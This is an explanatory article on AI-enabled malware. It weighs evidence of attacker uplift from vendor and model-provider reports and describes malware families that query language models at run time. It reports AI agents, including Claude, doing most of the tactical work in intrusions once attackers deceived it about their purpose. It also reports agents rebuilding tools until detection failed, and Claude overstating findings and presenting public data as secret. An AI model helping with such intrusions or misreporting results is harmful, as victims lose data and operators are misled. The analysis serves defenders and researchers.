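# AI-enabled malware and social engineering: attacker uplift, defences and disclosure

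## What AI-enabled malware is and how it reaches people

Malware is software made to harm a device's owner, for example by stealing data, spying or locking files for ransom. AI-enabled malware is malware that an attacker wrote or delivered with the help of artificial intelligence, or built to call an AI model while it runs. The AI is nearly always a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which writes prose and computer code on request. People who study attacks disagree about how much such models have strengthened attackers, partly because they dispute the facts and partly because the term "AI malware" has come to cover several quite different things.

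### An ordinary infection

The 2021 cyberattack on Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which provides the country's public health services, involved no known use of AI. On 16 March a user at the HSE received an email with an Excel file attached. The user opened the file two days later, and it infected the workstation with malware. Over the next eight weeks, criminals moved from that machine through the network, taking over administrator accounts and copying data. At one in the morning on 14 May they set off ransomware, malware that scrambles files and leaves a demand for payment. The HSE switched off all its computer systems, and many hospital staff went back to pen and paper. Ireland refused to pay. The attackers released the key to the files on 20 May anyway, but the HSE still needed until 21 September to restore 1,075 of its 1,087 applications. The dates come from PwC's *Conti cyber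 attack on the HSE* (2021), a review commissioned by the HSE's board. The HSE has since notified 90,000 people about the data theft.

The email was phishing, the kind of deceptive message that attackers send to many people. Spear phishing is tailored to one recipient, using that person's name, job or interests. Both are forms of social engineering, which means deceiving a person into an action that helps an attacker, such as opening a file or approving a login. The delivery channel is the route by which malware or its lure reaches the victim. At the HSE it was email, but it could have been an advertisement, a network login page or a software add-on, which people and filters may watch less closely.

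PwC judged that the attackers had used relatively well-known techniques and software. Security tools detected them several times before 14 May, but the HSE did not open an investigation. Attackers using familiar methods can therefore leave a national health service needing four months to recover, and any capability AI gives attackers adds to that existing threat.

### Five things called AI malware

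The simplest kind of AI-enabled malware is code written with AI. In June 2026 an intruder logged in to a company network with stolen credentials, ran a script that mapped the network's users and computers, and took data out through legitimate cloud tools. The security firm Huntress concluded that a language model had written the script. According to SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026), the signs were an unfilled placeholder for a server name, an excess of fallback methods and gaudy coloured output. Once written, a script like this runs like any other program, without needing a model.

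Attackers may instead use AI to write the lure for conventional malware. Demand for this among criminals seems high. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) found that almost every notable AI tool on sale in underground forums advertised some support for phishing. Lures can also be fake websites or cloned voices.

Run-time AI malware, which is rarer, queries a model while running on the victim's device and takes some of its commands from the model's answer. Defenders who search for known code have less to find, because part of the code does not exist until the model returns it. But Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro point out in *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* that these programs usually contain their access keys and their instructions to the model, and defenders can search for both.

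Attackers also distribute ordinary malware under AI brand names. Many people look for AI tools, and attackers offer them fake ones. The malware inside may use a design that is years old. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gathered 405 samples for *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). They included cryptocurrency miners whose only link to AI was the word "ChatGPT" in the filename.

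Finally, reports also put attacks on AI systems under the same heading. A coding assistant, doing the job its user gave it, may install a software package that an attacker has tampered with, or a competitor may query a model enough times to build an approximate copy. *A double-edged bleeding edge*, a classification of AI threats by Sophos, another security company, puts all such attacks in one half and the malicious use of AI in the other.

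AI-enabled malware includes code written with AI, lures written with AI and malware that uses AI while it runs, because in each case AI performs a task for the attacker. A cryptocurrency miner renamed after ChatGPT does not count, however much harm it does. An attack on an AI system does not count either, unless the attacker also used AI to carry it out.

Other sources define AI-enabled malware differently. Paganini's *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* (2025) summarises a list from the research group SentinelLABS that is close to the five above. *AI Malware*, by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, counts only software whose development or behaviour depends on a generative model, which excludes a conventional program delivered by an AI-written email. Unit 42 counted anything with AI in its function, delivery or branding. Whether an infection is counted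 can therefore depend on the source.

Counting these cases together can make statistics misleading. Sophos gives the example of a headline announcing that AI-related incidents are up 300%, a figure that is meaningless if it combines phishing emails written by a chatbot with coding assistants that installed a bad package. The sample Unit 42 found at the most organisations, more than 50, was an installer posing as a recipe application. Unit 42's account describes no AI in it beyond the branding, so that number doesn't measure how much language models help malware authors. The cases also need different defences. Downloading software only from its real maker protects against a fake ChatGPT but not against a well-written email, and a tampered package calls for limits on what the coding assistant may install.

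Loose labelling has led to worse errors. Expel's *AI malware* describes a research paper that linked generative AI to WannaCry, a ransomware outbreak that happened in 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT existed. "Not a single claim in this report is factual," said the security researcher Marcus Hutchins. The paper's publishers withdrew it, but executives had already cited it to justify security spending.

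### Dual use

Suppose a hospital technician finds a file of code on a workstation and asks a chatbot whether it is malicious and what it does. The technician needs the answer quickly. The person who wrote the file could send the same request to learn what a defender would make of it, and the company running the chatbot may see nothing but the request. Answering will sometimes help the file's author, but refusing would fail the technician.

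A technology is dual-use if it can serve both harmful and beneficial ends. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) considered this unavoidable for AI, writing that "artificial intelligence is dual-use in the same sense that human intelligence is."

In 2025 SentinelLABS found a real counterpart to the chatbot example, a toolkit containing a program that prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 to write ransomware. According to The Hacker News (2025), the kit also held a scanner that prompted the model to judge whether a piece of code was malicious and to write an analysis of it. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, called the scanner a clear example of dual use. Recorded Future concluded from the scanner that the whole kit was almost certainly a harmless experiment. SentinelLABS found no evidence that anyone had deployed the kit, and thought it might be a proof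 of concept (code written to show that a technique works, without being used on real victims) or a tool for authorised security testing. These specialists could only estimate the kit's purpose even with the files to examine, and a model provider that sees a single request has less evidence than they did.

### Uplift

Uplift is how much better an attacker does with AI than the same attacker would do without it, in success, speed, scale or cost. The comparison must assume that the attacker without AI can still use search engines and free hacking tools, and can hire other criminals.

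Suppose a fraudster writes 20 tailored messages a day by hand and 1,000 a day with a model. If one recipient in a hundred opens the attachment in either case, she now infects ten people a day instead of one every five days. Observers could correctly report either "huge uplift", because her scale has grown fiftyfold, or "no uplift", because her success rate has not changed.

Traces of AI in an attack do not establish uplift. The intruder in the Huntress case already had stolen credentials, and intruders were mapping networks long before language models existed. The model may have saved him the few minutes it takes to download a free tool, or it may have let him complete a step he could not have managed otherwise. The recovered script would look the same in either case. Evidence on FunkSec, a ransomware strain that several researchers believe was partly written with AI, is also inconclusive.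 Unit 42 found seven versions built within six days in January 2025 and took the pace as a sign of AI assistance. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured how fast the same developer works without AI.

### Who sees the attacks

Model providers, the companies that run the models, see what attackers ask for. Anthropic, which makes Claude, based a 2026 report on 13,873 observations of malicious activity. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that an Iranian state group disclosed the address of its own control server while asking Gemini for help with a script, and that Google used the address to disrupt the campaign. But providers generally cannot see what happens to an answer after it leaves the chat, so they cannot tell whether anyone was infected. They also cannot see activity on rival services or on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the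 developer's supervision.

Security vendors see malware when it reaches the devices and networks they protect. Their products send back data, called telemetry, which shows which files arrived and how they behaved, but seldom how the author wrote them. Telemetry also covers only the vendors' customers. Unit 42's figures, for instance, describe devices that Palo Alto Networks was already defending, in a period that ended in June 2025. A few researchers have found a way to study both how attackers write malware and how it behaves once it arrives. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, analysed logs of prompts that Cisco's research group Talos had collected from attackers' own machines.

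Incident responders, who arrive after a break-in, can reconstruct a single intrusion from the first email to the last stolen file, as investigators did for the HSE. They also see the human mistakes that telemetry misses. But they see only the attacks that somebody noticed and paid to have examined, so their cases include few examples of defences that worked.

Governments have legal powers that companies lack, but they use them slowly. Irish police obtained copies of the stolen HSE files under a mutual legal assistance treaty seven months after the attack. Governments also collect data on ransom payments. PwC cites FinCEN, a US Treasury agency, whose reports of suspicious transactions pointed to $590 million in ransomware payments in the first half of 2021, compared with $416 million in all of 2020. Such figures show how much ransomware earns, but not whether AI helped.

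Most of the public evidence comes from companies with something to sell, which can benefit from overstating the threat or from reassuring customers about their products. Recorded Future counted four announcements of a "first-ever" AI attack or AI malware between July and November 2025. Other researchers then challenged many of the claims in them as academic or underwhelming. Unit 42 said its parent company's products blocked every sample that reached a customer, a claim that also advertises those products.

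### From the warnings of 2018 to 2025

Brundage and colleagues, 26 authors from universities, AI companies and civil-society groups, published their warning in February 2018. Their argument about phishing is still a useful way to frame the question. Generic phishing takes little effort but mostly fails, while spear phishing works better but takes skilled labour, so attackers must choose between scale and effectiveness. A machine that did the research and writing would ease that choice. This was a forecast, as they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, only experiments by security researchers. However, 62% of respondents in a survey at the Black Hat security conference expected such attacks within a year. At Black Hat in August 2018, IBM showed DeepLocker, a proof of concept that hid ransomware inside a harmless application. A neural network released the ransomware only when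 it recognised the intended victim, for example by face, voice or location. IBM Research said in *DeepLocker* (2018) that it built the program because defenders had to understand such attacks to prepare for them.

Language models let more people attempt cyberattacks. In July 2023 a seller launched WormGPT, which Unit 42 describes as one of the first widely recognised commercial models made for malicious use. Its creator claimed to have further trained an open model on malware-related data, but Expel says it was an open model instructed to help people do harm. Prototypes of AI-enabled malware followed over the next two years. In June 2025 Google identified malware that the Russian state-backed group APT28 was using against Ukraine. The malware, which Google named PROMPTSTEAL, got its commands from a language model as it ran. Google had not seen malware do this in a live operation before.

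### Two views of uplift, and a separate dispute

On one view, AI has already made attackers much stronger. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a move to the "industrial-scale application of generative models" by attackers, and the November edition, *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (2026), reports that they have moved beyond basic prompting to autonomous systems made of several AI agents. On another view, AI has changed how people write malware more than how well it works. Unit 42 says existing defences catch AI-enabled samples the same way they catch any others, and Recorded Future calls AI a force multiplier for methods attackers already had. The two views are partly compatible, since an attacker can produce far more malware without any one piece being harder to stop, but they disagree about how much that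 extra output achieves against real defences and real people.

Knowing how much AI helps attackers would not settle what researchers should publish. Someone who thinks it has helped little so far may still want a working demonstration of AI-enabled malware kept private, while someone who thinks it has helped a great deal may want the demonstration published at once so that defenders can catch up. IBM presented DeepLocker at a conference so that defenders could learn from it. The same year, Brundage and colleagues suggested that researchers in areas of special concern assess the risks before publishing. They looked to computer security for models, including what is now called coordinated disclosure, in which researchers first tell those who can fix a flaw and then tell the public after an agreed time.

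## The view that AI has already made attackers much stronger

People who watch attackers use AI make the strongest case that it has already changed what attackers can do. Anthropic's threat intelligence team studies accounts that misuse Claude. Google's team does the same for Gemini and also draws on break-ins investigated by the company's incident responders. Neither team thinks the attackers have invented much. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026, says "The attacks themselves are familiar." On this view, attacks now take less skilled labour because attackers hand models much of the work that people used to do, such as studying a target, breaking in, writing tools and sorting what they stole. Models do this work quickly and against many victims at once.

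If AI has already made attackers much stronger, a lone criminal can run the kind of campaign that once took a state agency, people can supervise attacks while AI agents do the work, and attackers can rebuild their malware faster than defenders learn to recognise it. Agents are AI models that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. These claims rest on different kinds of evidence. Logs record what a model did, but investigators have to infer the attacker's identity from clues such as working hours and choice of targets. To judge uplift, they would have to compare what attackers did with AI to what the same attackers would have done without it, which nobody observed.

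### The gap between states and individuals

The argument took shape in August 2025, when Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* described a criminal who had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in a month of data thefts that may have hit 17 or more organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude helped with the break-ins and analysed the victims' finances to work out how much ransom to demand, up to about half a million dollars. Anthropic concluded that one operator could now have the impact of an entire criminal team.

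By September 2026 Anthropic was writing that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. Google's analysts take a similar line, as Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, reported the same month. Anthropic's main criminal example is GTG-50014, its label for several clusters of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective notorious for stealing data in bulk and threatening to leak it. (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's term for attackers who misuse AI.)

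One French-speaking operator collected 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for access keys developers had left in them. Another affiliate broke into an online software supplier and used that access to take data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, this affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which can open an account without a password, from over 40 companies' cloud systems. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of that work. In a different break-in, the attackers used a single stolen token to gain full control of the victim's cloud environment in about three hours. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records.

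The operators set general goals and let the agents work out how to reach them. The operators may often not have understood the systems they had entered. People still picked the targets and made money from the data. Some operators ran their attacks using AI access stolen from victims. Anthropic banned the accounts it found and worked with the authorities and the victims to repair the damage.

The speeds are the best-supported part of this account, because Anthropic could see the agents at work. Some of the reported damage is based on the attackers' own claim that they could control an energy company's car chargers in customers' homes. The link to ShinyHunters is only suspected.

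The evidence for a change from the past is weaker. Anthropic writes that campaigns like these "would have required many skilled operators and specialist knowledge" only a year earlier, but it also acknowledges that criminals were searching the internet for ways in, and stealing data for extortion, before they had AI. Agents that worked through 40 companies' systems in a day and a half very probably saved labour, but nobody can tell from the logs whether they replaced two people or twenty.

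A political hacker whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 may be a better example. This French speaker targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties and media outlets, and broke into at least 14. Because the hacker worked alone, AI is a more likely explanation for the campaign's size, though a very skilled hacker might have done much of it without AI.

Anthropic's economic argument is that agents lower the cost of an attack while leaving the payoff much the same, so attacks can increase even if attackers don't become more skilled. Suppose breaking into a small firm costs a criminal $5,000 in labour and brings in $3,000 on average, so she leaves it alone. If agents cut her cost to $500, the firm becomes worth attacking. Attacks should then spread to victims who were previously too small to be profitable.

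Anthropic's case studies are poor evidence of that spread, because the company says they "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel activity it had found. They show what some attackers have managed with Claude, but cannot show how many others do the same or whether the average attack has become cheaper. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's team, makes a much broader claim in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. He thinks we can assume that all attackers now use AI in some way and have benefited from it. The same article gives impressive evidence about one group of attackers, whose agents compromised a cloud system, then planned, built and ran a mass theft of credentials, all in under six hours.

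### An exploit that Google attributes to AI

States have also had better tools. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and the most prized exploits use zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group disclosed the first zero-day exploit held by attackers that it believes they developed with AI.

The attackers were prominent criminals working together, whom Google has not named. Their exploit worked against a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web browser. It would have let an intruder with a valid username and password skip the second login check, such as a code from a phone. The criminals planned to use it on many victims at once. Google warned the tool's maker, which fixed the flaw. Google says only that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use.

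Google does not believe the attackers used Gemini, so it had no logs of its own to check. Its "high confidence" that they used some AI model comes from the exploit. The code had an unusual number of explanatory comments, a tidy textbook layout and a made-up severity score for the flaw. Google also pointed to the type of flaw, a mistaken assumption about trust that a developer had written into the login process. Language models are good at noticing such contradictions, which conventional scanners tend to miss. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency who saw the research before publication, called it "the closest thing yet to a fingerprint at the crime scene", according to Quartz (2026).

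The comments and the invented score are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. Google said in its report that it had high confidence that AI supported both the discovery and the exploit. However, CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it* reported that Google had yet to determine whether AI discovered the flaw. AI discovery is more plausible because the flaw was a logic error, but people find logic errors too.

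Google also withheld the name of the software and how it found the exploit, so outsiders have little to check. Hultquist told CyberScoop that the case was "probably the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but one exploit is weak evidence of how many others exist. The criminals might also have obtained a zero-day without AI. In Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026), Hultquist says that criminals use zero-days, often in fast mass attacks, because extortion requires them to keep changing targets.

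Anthropic has more direct evidence that AI can find flaws for attackers. It observed a Chinese-speaking espionage group using Claude around the clock to search for weaknesses in security products and network devices. Two of the group's members were undergraduates. One of these efforts produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and the group confirmed several flaws in one security product in the group's own laboratory. Anthropic's logs include the search as well as the finished code, so it does not have to infer AI's role from the style of a script.

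### How much people still do

In the best-known case of attackers supervising AI, GTG-1002, which Anthropic believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group, used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and described it that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude mapped the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, tested stolen credentials and sorted data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets, and Claude needed their approval to break in, use stolen credentials and take data out. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over ten days, it banned the accounts it identified and notified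 affected organisations and the authorities.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, a figure it inferred from the pace, volume and patterns of activity in its logs. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic put human involvement at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". That announcement originally gave the peak speed as thousands of requests per second. A day later Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second, which is still faster than any person could work but hundreds of times slower than first stated.

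Figures for AI's share of the tactical work exclude the preparation. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the hardest part was building the framework, the software that gave Claude its tasks and organised the results, and that people had to do this. He thought the campaign would otherwise have taken "a team of about 10 folks". Klein had seen the logs, but his estimate is still an informed guess, because nobody observed a human team of that size attacking the same targets.

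Outside specialists soon objected. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the techniques were off-the-shelf and already detectable, and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as server addresses, that defenders can use to check whether the same intruders have entered their systems. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others it has agreements with. This left everyone else unable to check the account. Anthropic's September 2026 report did include indicators for several groups.

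Beaumont's point about technique is a weaker objection than it seems, because Anthropic's argument is about the cost of familiar attacks. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, raised a harder question. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks, but wrote that "we still don't know which tasks were truly accelerated by AI" and which ones standard tools could have done. Without an answer, even an exact percentage of work done by AI would not measure uplift, because a free scanner also does a large share of the work in an ordinary attack.

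In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), the security specialist Dan Tentler asked why models would obey attackers so readily when they gave everyone else flattery, refusals and nonsense. But Claude gave the attackers nonsense too. By Anthropic's own account, it overstated its findings, produced credentials that did not work and presented public information as secret, so people had to check its results. Attackers can tolerate many such failures, though, because they can try another password when one fails, while a company that runs faulty code loses customers.

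Ars Technica also asked how useful the automation was if so few attacks succeeded. A handful of successes in 30 attempts might be a poor result for ten experts but an excellent one for a single operator. Since nobody knows how a human team would have done against those targets, the low success rate is weak evidence either way. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reported that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. That motive, if real, would not prove the logs wrong, but it would be a reason to want outsiders to see them.

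The link to China is a separate inference. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese operations, and targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also mostly kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop work on a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not disclose. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose maker was likely to catch them, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. Who the attackers were affects what the case can prove about states and individuals, but not how much work Claude did. If Anthropic is right that GTG-1002 was a well-resourced state group, the campaign shows AI saving labour for an attacker that was already strong, and doesn't show whether AI can make a weak attacker strong.

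Attackers have since gone further. In November 2026, Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, described an operation whose tools succeeded on their own but traded stealth for speed, leaving noisy traces. Google titled its own post *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026). Someone still seems to have been in charge of the "fully automated" attack. According to Mancini (2026), in *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*, Google's analysts place the threat at a stage where AI carries out several phases of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Hultquist said that these attacks use no "groundbreaking methods" but go after unfixed flaws with "much greater speed and scale".

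Anthropic's later cases also include agents that worked for hours or days with minimal supervision. But the company warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm. In several of the most serious compromises in its September 2026 report, a person directed every step.

### Who pays when defenders detect a tool

The evidence that attackers can retool faster than defenders respond comes mainly from GTG-20006, which Anthropic considers a Russian espionage operation. Anthropic says its attribution fits public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state hacking group. One operator spoke Russian, and the targets suited Russian interests. They included ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and arms companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic counts more than 20 organisations, including some that appeared only in the group's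 plans or early scouting.

In the confirmed thefts, the group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. It took email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. It also used hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests' devices.

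AI helped at every point, gathering information on targets, setting up and sending phishing emails, running commands inside victims' systems and organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected one of the group's tools, agents rebuilt it until it went undetected. People chose each target and stepped in mainly to refine the automated workflows. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity and shared intelligence with the authorities. Losing Claude would slow such a group down, but would not by itself remove it from networks it had already entered or stop it from switching to another model.

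Anthropic concludes that "AI has inverted the cost back onto defenders". Its reasoning starts from signatures, the patterns that security software uses to recognise known malware. Once a vendor has a sample from one customer, it can send the signature to all the others, and the attackers must build something new. If the signature takes the vendor a day to produce and a replacement tool takes the attackers a month, every detection favours the defenders. If AI agents can replace the tool overnight, a detection barely delays the attackers, and the defenders have to start again.

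Anthropic saw the agents rebuild the tools, but a model provider cannot see how long the rebuilt tools lasted on victims' devices before a security product caught them. Without that information, it is not possible to tell whether attackers or defenders are winning. Anthropic accordingly says that attackers can outpace new detections "at least in theory". The argument also leaves out a disadvantage of running the operation through Claude, which is that the group gave an American company a record of its targets and methods. A human programmer in the group's own office would not have done so.

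The argument is also limited to what Anthropic calls "static detections alone". A tool still has to do the same job after its code is changed. A rebuilt password stealer, for example, still has to read the passwords stored in a browser and send them somewhere, so security software that watches for those actions may catch it even if nobody has seen its code before.

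## The view that AI changes how malware is written more than how well it works

Behavioural detection, which watches for harmful actions, can catch a program whoever wrote it. Researchers who doubt that AI has made malware much more dangerous start from that fact. As Unit 42 says of AI, "It changes how the code is authored, not how it executes." Behavioural detection should therefore work as well on a model's code as on a person's. Signature-based detection has more trouble because a model can write new code each time.

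### AI-written code that behaves like any other

Unit 42's best example is FunkSec, the ransomware whose seven versions in six days suggested AI help. It switches off Windows' built-in antivirus, deletes the backup copies Windows keeps and replaces the desktop wallpaper with a ransom note. For years, human programmers have been writing ransomware that does these things. Palo Alto Networks' software raised an alert for every version that ran on a customer's device.

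None of the samples that Unit 42 collected needed a new kind of detection, and few had reached a customer. Unit 42 concludes that getting malware to work against a defended organisation is a different problem from writing it, and one that malware authors have not yet solved with AI. But Unit 42 could only collect samples that somebody had already linked to AI, so it would miss a program written by a model if a careful author had deleted the telltale comments. If AI helps careful authors most, the study missed the most important cases. Its data from customers' devices also end in June 2025, before most of the attacks in Anthropic's and Google's recent reports.

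Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry outbreak, is also unimpressed by talk of AI malware. Expel, the security company that published his views, calls the change "a lower floor, not a higher ceiling", meaning that more people can attempt more attacks at less cost, but those with little skill get poor results and an organisation with sound basic security can cope. Most of the evidence supports the view that AI makes attacks easier to attempt, but the claim that it doesn't make the most capable attacks better is harder to accept after Anthropic watched an espionage group use Claude to find more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Finding unknown flaws in security products takes expertise, and a good zero-day can get an attacker past defences that would stop ordinary malware.

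AI can play only a small part in an attack, as it did in the intrusion that Huntress investigated in June 2026. According to Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*, the intruder logged in to a company server with stolen credentials and ran the AI-written mapping script within minutes. About half an hour later, the intruder brought in a legitimate cloud-upload program that criminals often use to steal data, and then returned with a well-known tool to look for more shared folders. Huntress found signs of AI only in the script and writes that AI "isn't changing the game by any means" in this case.

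The script was clumsy too. It had five ways of finding the server that manages the network's accounts, where a person would probably have written one or two, and it produced a polished web page about the data it had collected. The title described the script as fully fixed, so Huntress suspects the intruder kept pasting error messages into a chatbot until the code ran.

Even so, the model gave the intruder a new script for mapping the network, and no security product had a signature for it. Products immediately recognise the popular free tools for that job. Huntress recommends watching for the mapping itself, since any such script must query the network for its lists of users and computers. Huntress sells that kind of monitoring, but the reasoning applies to other vendors' products too. The alert also has to come quickly, because in this case the tool for taking data out arrived about half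 an hour after the script.

### What attackers ask models to do

The prompt logs that Cisco Talos collected from attackers' machines are better evidence of AI's contribution than a recovered file, because they record the requests behind the code. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor leave these logs on the user's computer. Biasini sorted the activity into three kinds. Some attackers had models write malware, some used them to run criminal campaigns on a larger scale, and many used them to look for security flaws. The models' safeguards stopped very little of this.

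What attackers got from the models depended largely on their existing skill. Beginners wrote programs that technically worked but did little, and struggled to improve them. Cisco Talos' *Why metaphor may dictate your security strategy*, a newsletter that summarises the research, calls the result "buggy malware". Skilled attackers pushed the models much further and built what Biasini calls "astonishing capabilities".

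Sceptics can fairly cite the beginners and their opponents can cite the experts, but the logs are not enough to settle the disagreement. This is partly because they come only from attackers careless enough to leave them where Talos could get them, and partly because a skilled programmer might have built much the same thing without a model. The beginners' failures may also be temporary. Arctic Wolf, another security company, found AI-written samples that do not run, but thinks attackers keep refining such code until it works.

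### Five families that use a model while they run

Run-time AI malware is the hardest case for Unit 42's claim, because the model affects what the program does on the victim's device. It also has a new weakness, because it depends on an outside service that can refuse the request, return a useless answer or close the account, whereas a conventional program can carry its own instructions.

Google Threat Intelligence Group found PROMPTFLUX, a dropper (a program that installs other malware), in early June 2025. Its author intended Gemini to rewrite the program's code regularly so that antivirus software would not recognise it. In the samples Google examined, the author had switched off the rewriting function, and the program could not compromise a device. Google found no sign of its use on real victims. A rewritten dropper would still have to install its malware, so behavioural detection would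 have had much the same chance of catching each version. Using Gemini also made the project dependent on Google, which disabled the resources the author was using.

The Russian state group APT28 used PROMPTSTEAL, which Ukraine's computer emergency response team calls LameHug, in real attacks against Ukraine in 2025. The malware was disguised as an image-generation program. While it guided the user through making pictures, it prompted Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, to generate commands for collecting information about the computer and copying the user's documents. It ran these commands without checking them and sent the results to the attackers. Google has not published the number of victims.

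The commands were routine, and APT28 could have written them into the program. Having a model generate them kept them out of the file and allowed them to vary. But the malware then needed a connection to Hugging Face, the online platform that hosted the model, and access tokens that APT28 had probably stolen. If Hugging Face or the tokens' owners had cancelled the tokens, a copy already on a victim's computer would have received no commands. Google later found newer samples that hid their code better, so APT28 evidently thought the design was worth the risk.

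HONESTCUE, malware that Google first saw in September 2025, prompts Gemini to write the code for its second stage. That code downloads and starts another piece of malware, and it runs in memory without leaving a file on disk for antivirus software to scan. Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that the prompts would probably not look malicious to anyone who saw them without the rest of the program. It has not linked HONESTCUE to a known group, and suspects that it is the work of one person or a small team still testing an idea. No victims are known. Gemini supplies only a short piece of code that programmers write routinely, and the malware cannot do its main job when Gemini is unavailable.

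In the same February 2026 report, Google said it had not yet seen state-backed attackers achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". Google's analysts are now among the leading advocates of the view that AI has made attackers much stronger, so this statement is stronger evidence than it would be from a sceptic.

PROMPTSPY, an Android program that gives attackers remote control of a phone, uses a model to navigate the screen, which is harder to script in advance. Screens differ between phones, so a fixed list of taps that works on one may fail on another, while a model can adapt. The malware, which the security company ESET first identified, sends Gemini a description of the buttons and text on the screen, and Gemini returns where to tap or swipe. Early reports described it using this ability to keep itself running, but Google Threat Intelligence Group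 found in May 2026 that the design allowed for other goals too.

Google named no victims of PROMPTSPY. It found no apps containing the malware in its official store, and Android's built-in protection blocks the known versions. Google also disabled the resources behind it, but the developers built the malware so that operators can send an infected phone a new Gemini access key without reinstalling it.

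CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency, relies still more on the models. Malware usually receives its commands from a server that the attacker controls. According to *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026), this program instead prompts up to four commercial models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini) to choose its next action from a short list, then follows the most common answer. Fetterman, a researcher at Cisco Talos, argues that AI here takes over a whole phase of the attack, so the attack can continue while the attacker sleeps.

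Talos has not confirmed any use against victims, and it never saw the whole system run because the public version contained placeholder access keys. Traces in the file led to its developer's posts on criminal forums about card fraud. According to Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026), one action on the list had no code behind it. Fetterman described other weaknesses, including refusals, usage limits and garbled answers, and said that autonomy "exchanges some human limitations for model and infrastructure limitations". If all the models fail, the program can only wait and try again. Its traffic is also a clue for defenders, because few legitimate programs contact several AI providers while also reading the passwords that Windows holds in memory.

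Malware that operates unattended is less of an advance than it seems, since WannaCry spread by itself in 2017 without a language model. When the models select theft, CLOSEDQUORUM starts three theft functions at once, which a conventional program could run as soon as it reached a computer. Using a model to select actions is useful only if the best action varies between computers. Talos never saw the system run, so it could not test whether the models select actions better than a fixed order would.

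### The claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks

Some of the claims that sceptics dispute are badly inflated. In April 2025, for example, researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and employees of Safe Security, a cybersecurity company, wrote in a working paper that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks" in 2023 and 2024. They counted WannaCry as AI-powered.

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed 2,272 of 2,811 recorded incidents, or 80.83%, to attackers it called AI-enabled. It counted every incident listed for the eight groups it had given that label, including 815 for LockBit, whether or not AI had played any part in the attack.

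The labels were also doubtful. For Akira, a group with 314 incidents, the paper cited an article with "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025" in its title, but the headline figure covered two earlier years. Of the eight groups, only FunkSec also appears among Unit 42's AI-enabled samples from customers' devices, and it accounted for 74 incidents, less than 3% of the total.

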